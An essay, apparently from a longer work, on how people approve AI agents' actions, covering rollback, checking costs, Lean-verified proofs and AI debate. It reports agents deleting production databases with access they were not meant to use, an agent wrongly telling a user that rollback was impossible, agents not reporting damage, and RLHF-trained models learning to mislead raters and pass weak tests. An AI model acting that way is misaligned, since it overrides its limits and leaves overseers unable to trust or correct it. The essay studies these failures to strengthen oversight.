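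Later work gives agents hindsight about their own actions. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) has a model reassess each recorded action after seeing its result, and trains the agent on the reassessment. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through weeks of replayed real events. One version gives the agent a daily note of its past commitments, how they turned out and how many false alarms it raised, and a human approver could use the same note.

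A premortem can also help at the moment of decision. In this exercise, which Kahneman and Klein (2009) recommend in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. Before approving the pricing rule, the approver might suppose that a fifth of the company's small customers have left by June and try to explain why.

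### Approvers rarely learn which approvals were mistakes

Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgements were excellent, while Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident judgements were poor. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only where the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in intensive care learn to spot infections in newborn babies before blood tests detect them, whereas experts who make long-term political forecasts do no better than newspaper readers.

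A person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another that looks similar. Kahneman and Klein note that finance professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Their confidence in the first kind of judgement still carries over to the second. Similarly, an approver who has seen the results of a thousand shell commands, each within seconds, may feel just as sure about a pricing rule, but her confidence is not evidence that she is right. Early results can also mislead her. For example, revenue may rise in the first week after a price increase because customers on annual contracts can't leave yet.

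In a later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler likewise say that experience produces expertise only when the task is predictable and feedback is immediate and accurate. Where harm is rare and cues are weak, Kahneman and Klein would often replace the human judge with a statistical rule, as many lenders have done for personal loans. But a company can't build such a rule for its approvals unless someone has recorded how past ones turned out.

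Suppose an approver says yes to 40 actions a day and the consequences take 30 days to appear. She will have approved 1,200 actions before she sees the consequences of the first. If 0.92 percent of them are bad, as with the inattentive approver described earlier, about 11 are mistakes. Even if she stops approving bad actions on day 31, mistakes from the previous month will keep appearing for another 30 days. If the delay were one working hour, she would have only about five approvals whose consequences had not yet appeared.

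Breast cancer screening has the same problem, and doctors have worked out how to measure it. When a radiologist calls a woman back, further tests soon show whether she has cancer, but if the radiologist clears her, a mistake comes to light only if a doctor diagnoses cancer later. Doctors use the term "interval cancer" for one that surfaces between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

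*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted these cancers in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. One group had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image. In the other, AI decided which images needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Earlier results, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, had shown that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, with 44 percent less reading work. Those results didn't show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. Enrolment ended in December 2022, but the interval cancer rates weren't published until January 2026. They were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

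Nobody could calculate the catch rate until then. It was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent, with AI and 73.8 percent without. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. An all-clear therefore multiplied the odds of cancer by about 0.20 with AI and 0.27 without, by the formula for approvals. Despite its size, the trial could not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which ruled out the AI group being more than 20 percent worse.

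To follow up its approvals in a similar way, a company has to keep each request and answer, decide how long to look for failures, and trace each failure to the approval that allowed it. It also needs a lot of approvals. At the trial's rate of 1.76 late failures per 1,000, the month's 1,200 approvals would lead to about two late failures, far too few to judge one approver.

Then someone has to reread the original request, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that the approver made a mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports what radiologists found when they looked again at the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. They found visible signs in 37 and nothing in the other 82. In *Can artificial intelligence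 reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed 429 such cases using an additional middle category, "minimal signs". If failed approvals mostly come from requests where nothing looked wrong, telling the approver to be more careful won't help, and the company should put more information into the requests. Ideally, the reviewer should not know which requests ended badly, since warning signs are easier to see when you know the outcome.

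### Small steps can add up before anyone notices

Suppose the agent proposes a 3 percent price rise every week for ten weeks. Together the rises compound to about 34 percent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). An approver who would refuse a 34 percent rise might approve each 3 percent rise without much thought. Customer complaints would stop her after two or three rises if they came within days. But if customers take three months to react, all ten rises are in force before the first complaint, and nobody can tell which one caused it. The tenth request should therefore show the full 34 percent increase, which the approver can judge before customers react.

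### Ask before the action becomes permanent

If an approver receives a request after the money has been sent, refusing it won't stop the payment. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, write that a checkpoint after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". It is easy to place a checkpoint too late when the approver sees a different action from the one that matters. For example, a programmer may review a code change before it is merged, but after the agent's test run has already sent data to an outside service.

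The software itself must also hold the action back until a person approves it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She attributed the deletions to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history.

Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner can't reverse a payment that has settled, but a company can redesign the work so that irreversible steps come later. Drafts are the simplest way to do this. A draft email lets the approver read the exact text before any outsider does, and gives her time to ask the team about the promised date.

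Staging means trying the action on a separate copy of the system. If a code change crashes there, the approver has seen the result and doesn't have to predict it. Staging can't show how customers will respond to a new pricing rule, but applying the rule to 5 percent of them for a few months might. The copy also has to be properly separate from the live system. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models tasks on nine kinds of database. On Valkey, 57 trials ended in permanent loss of protected data. In 23 of these, the agent meant to clear the staging copy but emptied the live database, because every connection started there.

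A waiting period gives people time to cancel a command before its effect becomes permanent. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The hosting provider, Railway, already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Railway's admission that a deletion command sent by software ran immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to those commands.

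A waiting period helps only if the problem appears before it ends. The software should hide customer records immediately and delete them later, so that support staff discover the mistake while the records still exist. If the records stay visible until they are deleted, nobody gets a warning. A 48-hour wait would not help with the pricing rule.

Rollback restores an earlier state after the action has run. Cassandra, for example, is a database that by default saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, it permanently lost no protected data in 432 trials, while MySQL and SQLite lost some in 15 percent. The gap overstates the danger to live data, because more than half of the losses across all the databases involved only a backup copy of one table, and the researchers had set up MySQL so that its change log couldn't rebuild the data. The lost backups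 are still a warning, since agents deleted them when told to tidy up or free space. Kaya and colleagues also describe three real incidents, including PocketOS, in which an agent deleted a live database but the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

Rollback also gets harder with time, because after a month's delay there may be a month of other people's work to protect. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then let a colleague edit a different paragraph. Restoring the saved original erased the colleague's work every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but if the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

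An approver can therefore ask for the recovery plan along with the request. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that works out the recovery steps before the action runs, so a person can inspect them. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats an action that depends on a backup as irreversible unless the software has confirmed the backup beforehand. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and other public documents about agents and found that only two clearly described recovery.

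### Reversible actions can still need approval

One could reasonably object that actions that can be undone shouldn't need approval, since people could reverse the few bad results and would face fewer interruptions. This works for the code change that crashes on startup, because the failure is obvious and one command restores the old version.

Being able to undo an action helps less when nobody is checking its effects. Suppose the agent moves the folder of old build files to a bin that empties after 30 days, and the folder also holds files that the company needs for its annual audit. The move can be undone when the approver sees it, but if the accountant first looks for the files four months later, they will have been deleted. The pricing rule can be reversed at any time, but if it loses the company five customers a week and nobody notices for twelve weeks, the company will already have lost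 60 customers.

People can't rely on an agent to report the damage it causes. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20 percent of the trials in which agents caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. An agent can also be wrong about whether the damage can be undone. In July 2025, an agent built by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's own rollback feature restored the data.

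The company therefore can't decide which form of approval an action needs from reversibility alone. Before letting a reversible action run without approval, it should name someone to check the result and set a date for the check while the action can still be undone. For the build files, the accountant could look through the bin in the third week. For the pricing rule, someone with the authority to restore the old rule could compare cancellations with the previous year's every Friday.

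## Compare the cost of checking with the cost of doing

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute or two. You make sure that the printed numbers are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains every number from 1 to 9. The difference is even larger for factoring. Finding a factor of 25,591 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 37 divisions, while checking the answer 157 × 163 takes one multiplication.

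An essay full of factual claims takes much longer for a person to check than for an AI to write. An AI can write one with 40 claims in under a minute. At five minutes a claim, you would need more than three hours to look them all up, and you still wouldn't know what the essay had left out.

Computer scientists put problems like the sudoku in a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP for grids of any size, and the completed grid is the certificate. For the hardest problems in NP, finding a certificate probably takes exponentially longer than checking one, though nobody has proved it.

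There may be no short proof that a problem has no solution. Two sevens in one row show that this attempt at the sudoku failed, but someone else might still solve the puzzle. Approvers often face the same difficulty. An agent can support "the client agreed to this price" by attaching the client's email, but it has no similarly short proof that "nothing else uses this folder", even though a single program that uses the folder would disprove it.

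### Four kinds of request

How much a check costs depends on who or what can do it.

| The check is | Example | What the approver can do |
|---|---|---|
| cheap for a person | a payment that should match a signed contract | compare the two |
| cheap only for a machine | a mathematical proof 17 million lines long | read the claim and rely on the checker |
| about as costly as the work | a 600-line code change with no precise specification | check part of it, or find a cheaper question that would expose the likeliest faults |
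| possible only for the approver | whether to apologise to a client | decide what they want |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) borrows a distinction from the psychology of groups between tasks with a demonstrably correct answer and tasks that call for a judgement of value or taste. When a request depends on the approver's own wishes, such as whether the company wants to apologise, research can't settle it, and she needs a clear account of the options more than she needs evidence. Many requests mix the two kinds. The email to the client contains an apology, which is hers to decide on, and a delivery date, which the team can confirm or deny. If she reads the email for its tone and likes it, she may approve the date without having thought about it.

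The same check can also be easy for one person and impossible for another. According to research that Fok and Weld draw on, people can demonstrate an answer only to someone who knows enough to recognise a correct solution. A bookkeeper can compare an invoice with a contract in two minutes, but a new employee may not know which contract applies.

People can sometimes reduce the work of checking. With a precise specification, a machine can test code that a person would otherwise have to read. In debate, a second AI argues against the action, which is meant to point a person to the part worth checking.

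### When a machine checks the work

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument so that software can check it against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. By September 2026, Anthropic's AI could produce 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

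On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, and reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about 197 days. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day.

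People had to read only the statement of the theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that this statement takes up two lines of code. The theorem is that every zero of a certain function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Software checked the whole proof. One independently written checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64.

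The two lines depend on definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared math library, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the formal statement well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code.

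For most machine-checked work, people have not taken this much care over the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

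Someone would notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone stated the theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, a case that follows from one of Fermat's own arguments. The proof would compile and every checker would accept it, but it would not prove the theorem people cared about.

The statement can also be too long to check easily. According to the Xena blog, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Another project proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

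People can also mistake a valid check of one claim for a check of another. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw it with the paper could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

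Finally, the checker may be faulty. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that let malicious code get any statement, even a false one, accepted as proved. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw, but it had an unrelated one that an attacker could have exploited with the same proof. This is a good reason to use several checkers, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis.

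An approver who relies on a machine's check of an agent's work should read the requirement that the machine checked, confirm that it checked this version of the work, and find out who wrote the check. If the agent wrote both the billing code and its tests, it may have left refunds out of both. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone chose, whereas a formal proof covers every case in its statement.

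### People check when it seems worth the effort

An approver who accepts a bad action without checking it may be making a sensible use of her time. Suppose she thinks there is a chance q that the action is bad, and a chance d that a check would reveal it if so. Let L be what she would lose if the bad action ran, and k the cost of the check to her. Checking is worth it when

q × d × L > k.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

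The researchers measured over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. Without a highlighted path, over-reliance was higher on 25 by 25 mazes than on 10 by 10 mazes. Adding the path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on the larger one. The path did reduce over-reliance on 50 by 50 mazes, which were hard to solve but where the path was still fairly easy to follow.

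The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

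These results support the formula, since people responded to both the difficulty of checking and the reward for being right. But the highlighted path was an unusually good explanation, because it revealed the error every time the AI was wrong. An agent that has misread a contract will usually write an explanation based on the same misreading.

Fok and Weld found a similar pattern in earlier research. Their table covers 29 tests of AI explanations, most of which told people which features had influenced the AI. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair also did better than either alone when shown just the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted studies whose results were already public, so the pattern is weaker evidence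 than a successful prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance, which makes the two papers more convincing together.

An approver therefore needs evidence she can check more than she needs an account of how the agent reached its conclusion. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can help even if it does not describe the AI's actual reasoning. In their variation on the maze, an AI claims that one of three exits has the shortest route. Showing only the route to that exit won't help much, but showing the shortest route to each exit would. Similarly, an agent that recommends the cheapest of three suppliers should show all three quotes.

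Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that making evidence easier to reach doesn't guarantee that people will catch more errors. With their redesigned display, people still had to notice that the agent had misread a page, which is harder than seeing a line go through a wall.

### A payment and a code change

The figures for these two requests from the office agent are invented but plausible. The first is an $8,000 payment, which should match a contract that names the supplier, the price and the bank account. The bookkeeper needs two minutes to compare them. The second is a 600-line code change, which would have taken a programmer 12 hours to write and takes just as long to review properly. The reviewer could instead spend an hour running a few examples taken from the requirements, such as a charge followed by an equal refund.

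| | Compare payment with contract | Review all the code | Run examples from the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking, at $60 an hour | $2 | $720 | $60 |
| Chance that the action is bad | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the check reveals it | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Loss if a bad action runs | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected saving | $72 | $280 | $160 |

The payment check saves 36 times what it costs. The full code review costs more than it saves, and would pay for itself only if a defect cost the company more than about $20,600. A defect in the code that handles every customer's bill might well cost that much, but one in an internal report probably wouldn't. The one-hour check is worth doing even if a defect costs only $8,000, although it misses more than half of the defects.

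A reviewer may bear less of the loss than the company does. Suppose each reviewer feels only a tenth of it, as embarrassment or blame, but bears the whole cost of the check because other work is waiting. The expected saving on the payment falls to $7.20, which still justifies a two-minute check. For the one-hour code check, it falls to $16, against a cost of $60, so the reviewer will be tempted to look for signs of quality and click "approve". If the company wants her to spend the hour, it has to set that time aside, because telling her that the review is important doesn't reduce her other work.

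Both checks can also go wrong in ways the table leaves out. The bookkeeper should take the contract from the company's own files, because a fraudster who forges an invoice can attach a forged contract. The code reviewer should record which examples she ran, so that nobody later mistakes an hour of testing for a full review.

### What developers use in place of a full review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. One developer, whose code formed part of a larger system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others found ways to avoid this, especially for prototypes.

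Checking is slow partly because reading unfamiliar code takes time. One participant who only wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out code they had not written. Corrections add to the reviewing time because the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing a fault, so the developer feels obliged to review everything again. If a review takes two hours and the agent needs three attempts, the developer spends six hours reviewing. A diff against the last version the developer reviewed would save some of that time, if the earlier review was thorough.

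Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- Developers judged the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes, expecting anything seriously wrong to stand out.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

You can judge each shortcut by asking whether the developer would have seen anything different if the code had been bad. A good plan looks the same whether or not the agent followed it. Tests reveal some faults, but code can pass them and still be wrong, as the experiment on silent defects showed. A quick look can reveal a function that doesn't belong, but probably not a missing refund.

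Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is the weakest of the four, because the developer has no independent way to notice a mistake. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents that misunderstand an ambiguous request in the same way will agree on the wrong answer.

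One developer argued that people could stop reading agents' code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these captured everything the designer wanted. A machine could then check the code change easily, much like the Lean proof. But writing such tests may take as much thought as reviewing the code.

Interviews can't show how many faults these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the participants also worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review. Experienced developers at well-resourced companies probably have better ways to check an agent's code than most approvers do, yet even they found a full review too much work to do routinely.

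### Training on approval when checking is hard

If a developer trains an AI on people's approvals, the AI learns, in part, to satisfy the shortcuts those people use. The installation example from Lang and colleagues showed what can happen when raters see only part of the agent's work. The same problem can arise when raters see all of it but lack the time to check it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) demonstrated this with small models that are now well out of date. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people had access to the passage and three minutes each time to decide which of two answers was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so few people could have read a whole passage in that time. Another model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience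 had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. Having people rate every output during training would have been too expensive, so they used automatic substitutes. For the questions, they tried two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. One learned from ratings of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests in a standard set, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

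| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs people caught, before → after | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but its outputs were hardly more often correct. In one case people's judgements became less accurate than coin-tossing. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540), so they had not become lazier.

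The trained models had become better at passing the checks people could realistically make. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used fabricated evidence more convincingly. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made students more likely to rely on those tests.

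A further experiment suggests that the weak reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, they gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. A developer could therefore get a better training signal from expensive, careful checks on a sample of an agent's work than from quick approvals of all of it.

Wen and colleagues did not establish whether their models had learned anything about the people judging them. A model could have picked up habits that happened to win approval. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more general tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader will reward.

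This is hard to measure because graders and users often want the same things. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts using them. It may be seeking the reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues trained models on made-up documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader supposedly wanted.

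The result comes from one training run and from beliefs the researchers planted, so it doesn't show how often released agents behave this way. But it suggests that if an agent has learned to satisfy its grader and treats the approver as one, it may put its effort into whatever it expects her to check. That would do little harm with the payment, because she compares the invoice with a contract from the company's own files. With the code change, though, the agent could satisfy her by passing the tests and writing a clear summary, even if the code still ignores refunds.

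## Use a second AI to argue against the action

An approver who can't check a whole request can ask a second AI to find the part most worth checking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, who may know far less than either AI, then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

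A debate follows a single line of argument. In the paper's example, one AI recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists every point about beaches and weather, because each does best by making its strongest point. The debate ends when one AI expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

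Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AIs. Once the AIs have learned to win honestly, a developer could use their answers without running the debate. But an approval step can also use a debate directly, with the approver as judge. Suppose the agent argues for the $8,000 payment and a second AI, the critic, argues against it.

| The agent's claim | The critic's response |
|---|---|
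| The company ordered these goods at this price | accepts it |
| The goods arrived | accepts it |
| The account, which ends in 9026, belongs to the supplier | disputes it, because the signed contract gives an account ending in 4471 |
| The supplier later changed banks, and both companies signed an amendment with the new number | disputes it, because the amendment in the company's files gives a different number |

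The approver opens the amendment and looks at the account number. If it doesn't end in 9026, she refuses the payment. She doesn't need to check the order or the delivery, as long as she can assume the critic would have disputed them if it had found anything wrong.

### Why one disputed point can settle a large question

A critic can help check claims that have no short proof, such as the claim that nothing else uses the folder of old build files. If a capable critic searches hard and can't find another program that uses the folder, that is evidence for the claim.

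Longer debates can settle harder questions, such as how many prime numbers there are below a million. Suppose one AI says 78,498. The judge can't count them, so she asks for the number in each half of the range, and the AI answers 41,538 and 36,960. She checks that these add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and the second AI says which. The first AI then splits that half the same way. After about 20 splits, the two AIs disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

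Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only do quick checks will reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If the judge checks the answer of a single AI instead, she can settle only questions in NP, the class with short proofs. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more, including who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

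Perfect play may require more computation than any real machine can do. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real AIs and human judges.

### What a debate needs from the debaters and the judge

The judge has to see the last disputed fact, and the debaters must not be able to fake it. Irving and colleagues tried this with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, one AI argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter. The judge then chose the right digit for 88.9 percent of images. Having only two digits to choose from made its task easier, but the AI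 arguing for the wrong digit could pick the most convincing one. In the payment example, the software should fetch the amendment from the company's own files so that the debaters can't alter it.

Debate also depends on lies being no harder to refute than to tell. Irving and colleagues make the stronger assumption that telling a lie is harder than refuting it. But people aren't always hard to deceive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. False claims were as persuasive as true ones when people were unsure of the answer beforehand, and less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. No second AI answered the first, so the result is a reason to add a critic. But it also means that the critic can't rely on an unsure approver to sense which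 side is lying.

The debaters must also be about equally capable, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. A developer can arrange this by using two copies of one model, but the copies probably share blind spots. If the agent doesn't know that a customer's accounting software relies on the old billing format, a critic built on the same model may not know it either.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

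Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They first found ways to stop several simple tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the fix is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. Its opponent can then question the copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate.

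Researchers studying debate could not stop a dishonest debater from building an "obfuscated argument", a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither knows where. In their simplified example, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Nobody has factored this 617-digit number, but quick tests show that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X (apart from itself). The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to keep identifying a false one as the range narrows, it would have to find a factor.

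If a dishonest argument has 200 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. In the other 95 percent of cases, every step she checks is correct, so she can't tell the argument from an honest one of the same length. Assuming that any long argument is dishonest doesn't help, because an honest expert may also need many steps to explain to a layperson something the expert sees at once.

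Barnes and Christiano reported that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They gave worked examples but did not measure how often the arguments fooled judges, so their work shows that the tactic is possible but not how well it works. An agent could produce such an argument without intending to. If it defends the 600-line code change with a long explanation that contains one mistake it hasn't noticed, the critic may suspect a mistake but be unable to locate it.

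Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by having the debaters write out their reasoning in full. The opponent can then check every step and point to a false one, and the judge only has to check that step. They prove that the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is, so a person might check a few sentences of a contract hundreds of pages long.

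This works only if the AI can write its whole argument in a form that a patient person could check. For the code change, the AI would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Such a document could be far longer than the code.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need the full document. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and they debate that smaller claim next. If the argument has a flaw that neither AI can locate, the estimator can still give moderately low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show that any of them is unreasonable.

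Suppose the prover's case for the code change depends on ten claims, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each a 90 percent chance, and the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰), so the case fails even if the code is correct. The prover can win only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities change slightly. Several overlapping tests of the billing code could provide one, since doubt about any single test would not defeat the case.

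When no stable argument exists, the method rejects true claims along with false ones. In the approval formula, this preserves the catch rate but increases false refusals. The way the paper's first version defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects. The guarantee holds on average, and only for questions that an AI can break down into smaller ones in this way.

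### Early experiments hid a text from the judge

To test debate, researchers needed judges who knew less than the debaters. Many gave the debaters a long story that the judge could not see. Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who had read a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. People who hadn't read the full text were no better at choosing between the answers when they saw both arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments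 as with them.

Debate worked better in later studies, which compared it with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. An ordinary approval request is close to a consultancy because the approver hears only the agent's case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges who couldn't see the text were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and needed less information to decide. When the human debaters were more skilled, judges did better with debate and worse with consultancy. An approver who hears only from the agent may therefore do worse as agents get better at arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) extended the work to language models and found that debates between more persuasive models helped judges more.

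Some of this benefit comes from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also tested a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither adviser replies to the other.

| What the judge read | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser's case | 73.5% | 56.7% |
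| Separate cases for both answers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

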